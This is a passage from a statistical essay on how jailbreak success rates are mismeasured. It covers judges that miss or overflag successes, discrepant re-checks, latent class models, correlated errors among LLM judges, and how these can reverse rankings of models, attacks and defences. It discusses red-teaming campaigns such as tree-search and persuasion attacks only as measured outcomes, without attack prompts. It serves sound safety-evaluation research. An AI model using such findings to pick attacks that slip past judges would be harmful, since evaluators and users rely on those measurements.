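| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | Yes |
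| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | No |

In discrepant analysis, the laboratory retests nine people and assumes that the other 211 results are correct. The new test then appears to detect 45 of 46 cases (97.8%), but it actually detects 44 of 51 (86.3%). Most of the difference comes from the six people whose condition both tests missed.

Running a third test only on cases where the first two disagree can turn disagreements into agreements, but not the reverse. The FDA points out that apparent agreement would improve even if a coin flip replaced the third test. An unbiased estimate requires a reliable third test that is also run on a sample of the cases where the first two agreed.

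FAR.AI's check of its jailbreak judge has the same gap, because the team re-read only the responses on which the judge and a person disagreed. If ten of the 330 responses that both had called failures were actually successes, the judge's sensitivity would be 73.4% instead of 76.4%, a modest error. Re-reading a random sample of the 330 would show whether there is such an error.

The practice continues in medicine. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026) compared two tests for respiratory viruses and ran a third on specimens where they disagreed on any of four viruses. It took the majority result of the three as the correct answer and evaluated both original tests against it. Running the third test on every specimen wouldn't have changed those majorities, since two matching results already form a majority. The problem is that each original test helped determine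 the answer used to evaluate it.

Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, handled the same situation better. They also retested disagreements with a third test, but they reported those results separately, without changing their main comparison or using the third test to decide which of the first two was wrong.

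### Estimating the truth from imperfect judges

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews the options for researchers who have several imperfect tests and no reliable reference. One is a composite reference, which combines several tests by a rule fixed in advance and leaves out the test under evaluation. Franco's panel is a composite reference, although it isn't entirely separate from the scorer. Qwen3.7 Max scored most of the campaigns, and the panel includes Qwen3.8 Max, a later model from the same family. Qwen3.8 Max upheld about as many flags as GPT-6 Astra Pro, so it doesn't appear to have been unusually lenient.

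Another option is latent class analysis, which treats the correct verdict as a hidden variable and infers it from how often the tests agree. With two jailbreak judges, A and B, the chance that both flag a response is

true rate × sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B
+ (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity of A) × (1 − specificity of B)

Similar expressions give the chances that only A, only B or neither flags it. A single set of responses provides three independent figures, because the four chances must add up to 1, but there are five unknowns: the true rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

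In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that adding a second group with a different true rate solves this problem, because there are then six figures for six unknowns. A jailbreak team could use responses from two target models, as long as each judge was equally accurate on both. That assumption is doubtful. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can't generally be carried over from one AI agent to another, because they can depend on the records the judge reads.

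The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, handles larger panels of judges. In its usual form, it starts with the majority verdicts and estimates each judge's error rates against them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability that each response is a success, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. With three judges, one set of responses can be enough to estimate the error rates.

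These methods don't require human labels, but in their basic form they assume that the judges' verdicts are independent given the correct label. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states this assumption for Dawid-Skene.

Judges A and B in the 1,000-response example break this rule. Both flagged the same 30 failures, although independent errors would have produced only three or four such overlaps. Suppose they also score 1,000 responses from a second model with a true rate of 40%, and their error patterns stay the same. The Hui-Walter method then gives:

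| | Actual value | Hui-Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, first model | 10% | 13.4% |
| True rate, second model | 40% | 38.6% |
| Sensitivity of A | 65% | 73% |
| Sensitivity of B | 80% | 89% |
| Specificity of A | 95% | 98.6% |
| Specificity of B | 92.2% | 96.6% |

The method treats the judges' shared mistakes as evidence that they are right, so both look more accurate than they are. The team could not detect this from the data, because the estimates reproduce all the counts exactly.

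More complex latent class models allow for shared errors, but the analyst has to specify which tests share them. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tested one type on simulated medical data. It did substantially better than models that assumed independence when the researchers specified which pairs of tests were related, although its performance varied. They also note that the usual checks of model fit are unreliable for finding those pairs.

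The FDA warns that different statistical models can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates of accuracy, so it recommends reporting results from several of them. For a jailbreak study, a few hundred human labels would usually be more convincing than results from several models.

### When judges share mistakes

Medical tests can share errors because they measure the same substance or because they all work less well on mild cases (*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, 2024). Similarly, jailbreak judges may share errors because they learned from similar training data or because several of them do poorly on responses that only partly comply.

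If judges make the same mistakes, a vote may remove no more false flags than a single judge would. In the earlier example with five independent judges, a four-vote rule upholds on average only 0.3 of the 45 false flags. If each judge still upholds nine of the 45, but all five uphold the same nine, the rule upholds all nine.

A standard formula expresses this loss as an effective number of independent judges:

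effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation]

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

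On a general dataset, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Mixing strong and weak models helped more than mixing companies. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges on the safety dataset rose from 2.0 to 3.1, and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 67% to 71%.

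*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found similar overlap on another task, judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 items, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

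The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli also tried Dawid-Skene and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy, but neither method closed more than 11% of that gap on any dataset. These tasks didn't involve judging harm, so the exact figures may not carry over to jailbreaks.

Jailbreak judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured agreement among four judges on each of 100 requests. The judges averaged only about 57% accuracy on a balanced set of responses, and for several requests they were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels. Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear match with human ratings either.

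The judges also tended to get the same responses wrong. Schwinn and colleagues held out each judge in turn. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, the held-out judges were right 17% to 30% of the time, which is the accuracy range mentioned earlier. When exactly one of the other judges was right, the held-out judges were right 34% to 45% of the time.

Part of this pattern could come from judges flagging too much in general. If four judges each independently flagged 80% of successes and 66% of failures, they would be 57% accurate on a balanced set. But nearly all the responses that three of them got wrong would be failures, and the fourth would be right on only about 35% of them. The observed 17% to 30% is even lower, which suggests that the judges also share specific mistakes, although a stronger tendency to flag could explain this too. In either case, adding more judges of the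 same kind would do little to remove the false flags.

### Human mistakes and real disagreement

Human labels contain errors too. Schwinn and colleagues disputed about 5% of the paid labels in their spot check, but they checked only 90, so the share they would dispute overall could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. Even a 5% error rate matters when harmless responses far outnumber harmful ones, because people then mislabel more harmless responses than harmful ones. In their data, 21.6% of all labels were "harmful". If people had mislabelled 5% of each kind of response, the correct figure would be about 18.5%.

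People make more errors on difficult responses. When FAR.AI's team re-read the successes that its judge had apparently missed, it reversed 22% of the human labels, although its annotators generally agreed well. Annotators can therefore agree well overall but have a much higher error rate on the cases used to count the jailbreaks a judge missed.

A team auditing unflagged responses can reduce these errors by having two people independently label the whole sample and a third settle any disagreements. Re-reading only the successes the first person found would repeat the one-sided design within the audit, because nobody would look for the successes that person missed. Some errors will remain where the first two people made the same mistake, but these should be few if both are careful and work separately.

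Some disagreements come from different thresholds for harm rather than from mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues set theirs at level 3, partial compliance, on a five-point scale. Setting it at level 4 would give a lower success rate from the same ratings.

Statistical corrections can't settle this kind of disagreement, because they assume each response has one correct label. A latent class model would treat a judge with a stricter definition as if it were missing successes. *AGORA* (2026) identifies a related problem for Dawid-Skene. If quality is a matter of degree, the method's fixed categories are wrong, and part of the resulting error remains no matter how many items the judges rate.

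A team can learn which kind of disagreement it has by asking people to relabel some responses after a delay, without seeing their first labels. If someone labels the same response differently the second time, at least one of the two labels is a mistake, or the response is borderline. If two people are each consistent but disagree with each other, they are probably using different definitions. The team should then clarify its written definition and relabel the disputed responses, or publish a separate rate for each definition.

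The same approach could help explain Gemini's verdicts in Franco's study. Gemini may have missed many real jailbreaks, or it may have required more harmful detail than the other judges. If it used a stricter definition of a jailbreak, the 1.37% and 5.76% rates for Opus 4.8 measure different things, and both could be correct.

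## Comparing models, attacks and defences

Readers often use success rates to rank models, attacks or defences, and a ranking can be right even if every rate is too low. With a one-sided re-check, the ranking's accuracy depends on whether the first judge misses the same share of successes in each group. Medical researchers call the groups in a comparison "arms", and in a jailbreak study an arm might be a model, attack or defence.

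### When the ratio survives

With a perfect re-check, the confirmed rate in each arm is the judge's sensitivity in that arm times the true rate. Dividing one arm's rate by the other's gives

confirmed rate A / confirmed rate B
= (true rate A / true rate B) × (sensitivity in A / sensitivity in B)

If the two sensitivities are equal, they cancel in the ratio of the confirmed rates. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time against one model and 10% of the time against another, and the judge catches 65% of the successes against each. The confirmed rates are 13% and 6.5%. The first model's rate is still twice the second's, but the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 6.5.

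Unequal sensitivities distort the ratio and can reverse the order:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True successes | 200 | 150 |
| Successes the judge flags | 120 | 135 |
| Successes the judge misses | 80 | 15 |
| False alarms | 80 | 15 |
| True rate | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Raw rate | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Confirmed rate | 12.0% | 13.5% |

Attackers break model A more often than the other model, but the confirmed rates make A look safer. The raw rates ranked the two correctly only because the judge's false alarms happened to equal its misses for each model. More attempts wouldn't correct the ranking, because the confirmed rates would settle at 12% for A and 13.5% for the other model.

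The order reverses when the judge's sensitivities differ by a larger factor than the true rates do. Here the judge is 1.5 times as sensitive for model B, while A's true rate is only 1.33 times B's. If a reader has only the confirmed rates, and one is R times the other, their order is wrong only if the judge was more than R times as sensitive in the arm with the higher confirmed rate.

The same effect can make a defence look more effective than it is. Suppose a defence halves the true rate from 40% to 20%, but also changes the model's responses so that the judge flags 50% of successes instead of 80%. The confirmed rates are 32% and 10%, so the defence appears to prevent 69% of successful attacks, although it actually prevents 50%.

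### Does an identical panel keep the gaps intact?

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco argues that the panel's errors don't affect the comparison between the three Anthropic models. The same five judges re-checked every model's flagged responses, so any bias should move all the rates in the same direction and "leave the between-model gaps intact".

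But rates can all move in the same direction by different amounts, as they do when the voting rule changes. Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough to confirm a jailbreak, but a clearly lower rate under Franco's four-vote rule. Franco acknowledges that anyone quoting this comparison should also give the voting rule. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

The panel also can't correct for differences in the first stage. For the tree-search attack, TAP, Qwen3.7 Max scored the responses from Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but when Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later, the attacking model did the scoring. The panel upheld 59.9% of the flags for Fable 5 and 93.8% for Fable 5.1.

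Such a large change is a reason to suspect that the two scorers also missed different shares of successes, but survival measures only precision, so it can't show whether they did. If the second scorer did miss more, Fable 5.1 is even easier to break than its confirmed rate suggests.

The persuasion attack, PAP, allows a cleaner comparison because Qwen3.7 Max scored both models. Survival still rose, from 54.1% for Fable 5 to 71.8% for Fable 5.1. Some increase is expected, because precision rises with the true success rate and the panel confirmed 597 successes against Fable 5.1 but only 33 against Fable 5, though survival should have risen more than it did.

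The panel rejected about 28 flags for Fable 5 and 234 for Fable 5.1. If the panel was right and the scorer missed few successes, the scorer wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the failed attempts that got a reply from Fable 5, and about 4.1% of those from Fable 5.1. Had the false-alarm rate been 0.6% for both models, about 95% of the Fable 5.1 flags would have survived. So the false-alarm rate differed between the models even though the scorer was the same. If the scorer generally flagged Fable 5.1's responses more readily, it probably also missed fewer of that model's successes. But the rate may have been higher just because Fable 5.1's failures were closer to the borderline.

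The next table shows how much the scorer's sensitivity would have to differ between models to overturn each ranking. Each model faced 7,826 attempts per attack. The last column assumes that the scorer caught 90% of successes from the model with the higher confirmed rate, and that the panel made no errors.

| Comparison, higher rate first | Confirmed successes | Ratio | Order reverses if sensitivity for the second model is below |
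|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8, TAP | 685 and 667 | 1.03 | 88% |
| Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, TAP | 667 and 393 | 1.70 | 53% |
| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, TAP | 685 and 393 | 1.74 | 52% |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8, PAP | 597 and 235 | 2.54 | 35% |
| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, PAP | 597 and 33 | 18.1 | 5% |

The last result is very hard to attribute to scorer error, since the scorer would have had to miss 95% of the successes against Fable 5. The first is effectively a tie. The TAP comparison between the two Fable models falls between these. A single scorer would probably not have such different miss rates on two related models, but two different scorers might.

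Franco is careful about this comparison for another reason. The attacking model changed too, from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to a newer one with 27 billion, and a stronger attacker would raise Fable 5.1's rate. Franco gives three reasons to doubt that this explains the whole gap:

- A stronger attacker should help with both kinds of attack, but the gap is far larger for persuasion than for tree search.
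- Tree-search success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, and a stronger attacker should not make a model safer.
- The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family.

Franco concludes that the direction of the difference is defensible but its size is uncertain, and notes that nobody has rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

These replies mostly concern the attacker, and the change of scorer weakens the second. Child-safety successes fell in the one campaign that used a different scorer. Under persuasion, where the scorer stayed the same, confirmed child-safety successes rose from 1 to 34. The new scorer may have missed some child-safety jailbreaks, although the model could also have improved against one attack and worsened against the other. Franco acknowledges that the set of responses sent to the panel "differs slightly" for the campaign with the new scorer.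 A random sample of unflagged TAP responses from each model would show whether the difference matters.

### Why sensitivity differs between arms

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores every system and is equally accurate on each. In their example, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the expected raw rates are 46% and 60%.

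The difference comes from the kind of mistakes the judge makes. The figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% for the first system, and 90% and 70% for the second. A perfect re-check of the flagged responses would give confirmed rates of 38% and 45%. The re-check would halve the gap between the two equally vulnerable systems, but the remaining 7 points come entirely from successful attacks that the judge missed.

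Judges have disagreed about which of two models is easier to break. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. If the ChatGPT judge was right and both judges scored the same responses, the rule-based judge caught at most 38% of the successful attacks on Haiku.

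Response length may be one cause. HarmBench found that measured success rates fall as models write longer responses. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful answer harmless, so they suspect that the judge's error rate changes with length. If the judge misses more successes in longer answers, a model that writes long answers will look safer than one that writes short answers.

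A response's tone can also affect a judge's verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apology at the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Models differ in how often they apologise, so this effect could bias comparisons between them. Attacks can also change how a response is structured. *MetaBreak* (2025) tested several jailbreak methods and found that two of them sometimes produced harmful content followed by a sudden refusal to continue. The SORRY-Bench judge counted such responses as failed attacks.

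Defences change responses on purpose, so they are especially likely to change a judge's error rates. Failure-First tested three sets of safety instructions on three models, using ten attack scenarios. The team first graded the 120 responses with keyword rules, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them all again:

| Instructions given to the model | Keyword rules | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 33.3% |
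| One line about safety | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Five safety rules | 40.0% | 3.3% |
| Instructions for detecting attacks | 30.0% | 6.7% |

The team had concluded from the keyword results that simple safety instructions did not help permissive models. The second grading suggested that the instructions worked but also made the keyword rules less accurate. Models with safety instructions often discussed the attack at length before declining, and the rules counted the discussion as compliance. When an attack demanded an answer in a fixed data format, some models refused within that format, for instance by entering "refuse" as the chosen action, and the rules counted those responses as successful attacks too.

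The experiment had only 30 responses per row, and the team reports that no difference between two conditions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. By Claude's grades, attacks on the most permissive model succeeded 10% of the time without instructions, 10% with one line and 0% with five rules, a difference of one response.

The errors here were mainly false alarms, but a defence could also cause the judge to miss successful attacks. If safety instructions lead a model to open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content, a judge that relies on the opening will miss more of them in the defended arm. Failure-First's data don't show whether this happened.

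*A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test defences, but it names circuit breakers as one that might make judging harder. Circuit breakers train a model to produce incoherent text when it gets an unsafe request. Such text could lead a judge to flag harmless outputs or miss harmful ones, so an evaluator can't assume that the judge is equally sensitive on the defended and undefended models.

### Reusing one set of labels for several arms

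Labelling responses is expensive, so researchers may want to measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct the results for every arm. Fiedler tested this by having two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer multiple-choice questions with known answers. A judge then read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right answer.

Fiedler measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity on Qwen's answers and used them in the Rogan-Gladen correction for both models. A team might do this if it had labels for an old model but not for its replacement. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge:

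| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind Qwen. This was further from the truth than the uncorrected result, and the confidence interval did not reveal the error. The judge recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Applying the judge's error rates for Qwen to Gemma lowered Gemma's estimated accuracy to 24.4%, when its true accuracy was 76.6%.

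Fiedler gives a formula for this error when the calibration set is large:

bias = [true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity] / Youden's index

The differences are the judge's values for the new model minus its values for the model with labels, and Youden's index is calculated for the model with labels. For Gemma in biology, the formula predicts an error of −46 points, which accounts for most of the observed 52-point error. Jailbreak success rates are often much lower than these accuracies, which makes specificity more important. At a true rate of 5%, a difference in specificity affects the error 19 times as much as an equal difference in sensitivity.

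Testing whether the judge's accuracy differs between the models isn't enough to prevent misleading comparisons. In mathematics, the difference in Youden's index was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a confident lead when the two models were almost level. Separate labels for each model worked better, particularly with PPI++, although PPI++ also overstated Gemma's lead in biology.

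*ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of multi-turn jailbreaks, relied on shared labels without correcting anything. The researchers pooled 300 conversations from eight attacker-target pairings, fewer than 40 per pairing, and tested their judge on them after excluding some with formatting errors. The judge wrongly flagged about 12% of failures and missed about 15% of successes. The researchers converted these error rates into an error margin of about 2.5 percentage points and noted that all their reported gaps were larger.

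With those error rates, however, a true rate of 80% would come out as about 70%, and a true rate of 10% as about 19%. The measured rate stays within 2.5 points of the true rate only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. The pooled figures could also hide differences between pairings. If the judge missed 5% of successes for one pairing and 25% for another, their measured rates would differ by 10 points even if both true rates were 50%.

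Sharing one audit of unflagged responses across models causes a similar problem. In the example with models A and B, the judge missed 80 successes among A's 800 unflagged responses and 15 among B's 850. The pooled false omission rate is 5.8%. Using it for both models gives corrected rates of 16.6% for A and 18.4% for B, so the order is still wrong.

### Correcting each arm and comparing the results

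Before correcting the success rates, a team should check that every arm had the same number of attempts per goal. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks, DeepInception and rewriting, by changing only the number and arrangement of attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defences, avoids this problem by giving attacks of the same type an equal number of queries to the target model.

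The team then draws a separate random sample of unflagged responses from each arm. Reviewers should see responses from all the arms in one shuffled queue, with the names of the models, attacks and defences removed.

Suppose the team checks 200 unflagged responses from each model in the example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all re-checked | 200 | 150 |
| Flags upheld | 120 | 135 |
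| Unflagged | 800 | 850 |
| Unflagged, re-checked at random | 200 | 200 |
| Successes found among those | 20 | 4 |
| Corrected rate | 20.0% | 15.2% |

The Begg and Greenes correction, applied to each arm separately, puts the models back in the right order, with a difference of 4.8 percentage points. The variance of each corrected rate has two parts, one for the limited number of attempts and one for the limited number of checks:

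variance = t(1 − t)/N + u² × f(1 − f)/n × (1 − n/U)

Here t is the corrected rate, N the number of attempts, u the unflagged share, f the false omission rate, U the number of unflagged responses and n the number of those checked. If the arms are independent, the variance of the difference between their corrected rates is the sum of the two rates' variances. In the example, the standard error of the difference (the square root of its variance) is 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 9.4 points.

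The comparison should report the interval for the difference. The separate intervals for the two models run from 16.2% to 23.8% and from 12.5% to 17.9%, and a reader might wrongly conclude from their overlap that the data can't distinguish the models. Still, the evidence for a difference is weak. The approximation is rough when one arm has only four misses, and the interval for the difference would have included zero with 100 checks per arm instead of 200.

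When both models were tested on the same requests, their results aren't independent, because some requests are easier to fulfil than others. Fiedler recommends a bootstrap that resamples the requests and keeps both models' responses to each one together. This usually gives a narrower interval for the difference. It also works for studies with several attempts per request, as long as it keeps all the attempts at each request together.

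Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers report the judge's accuracy separately for each target system and attack method. The audit provides these numbers. Here the judge's estimated sensitivity is 60% for model A and 89% for model B, which is why the confirmed rates put the models in the wrong order.

A study of three models and eight attacks has 24 arms, so checking 200 responses in each would mean reading 4,800. A team that can't read that many can start with the comparisons that matter to its conclusions and have close confirmed rates. In Franco's study, auditing the tree-search responses could change the ranking of all three models. Auditing the persuasion responses would improve the estimated rates but would be very unlikely to make Fable 5 look easier to break than Fable 5.1.
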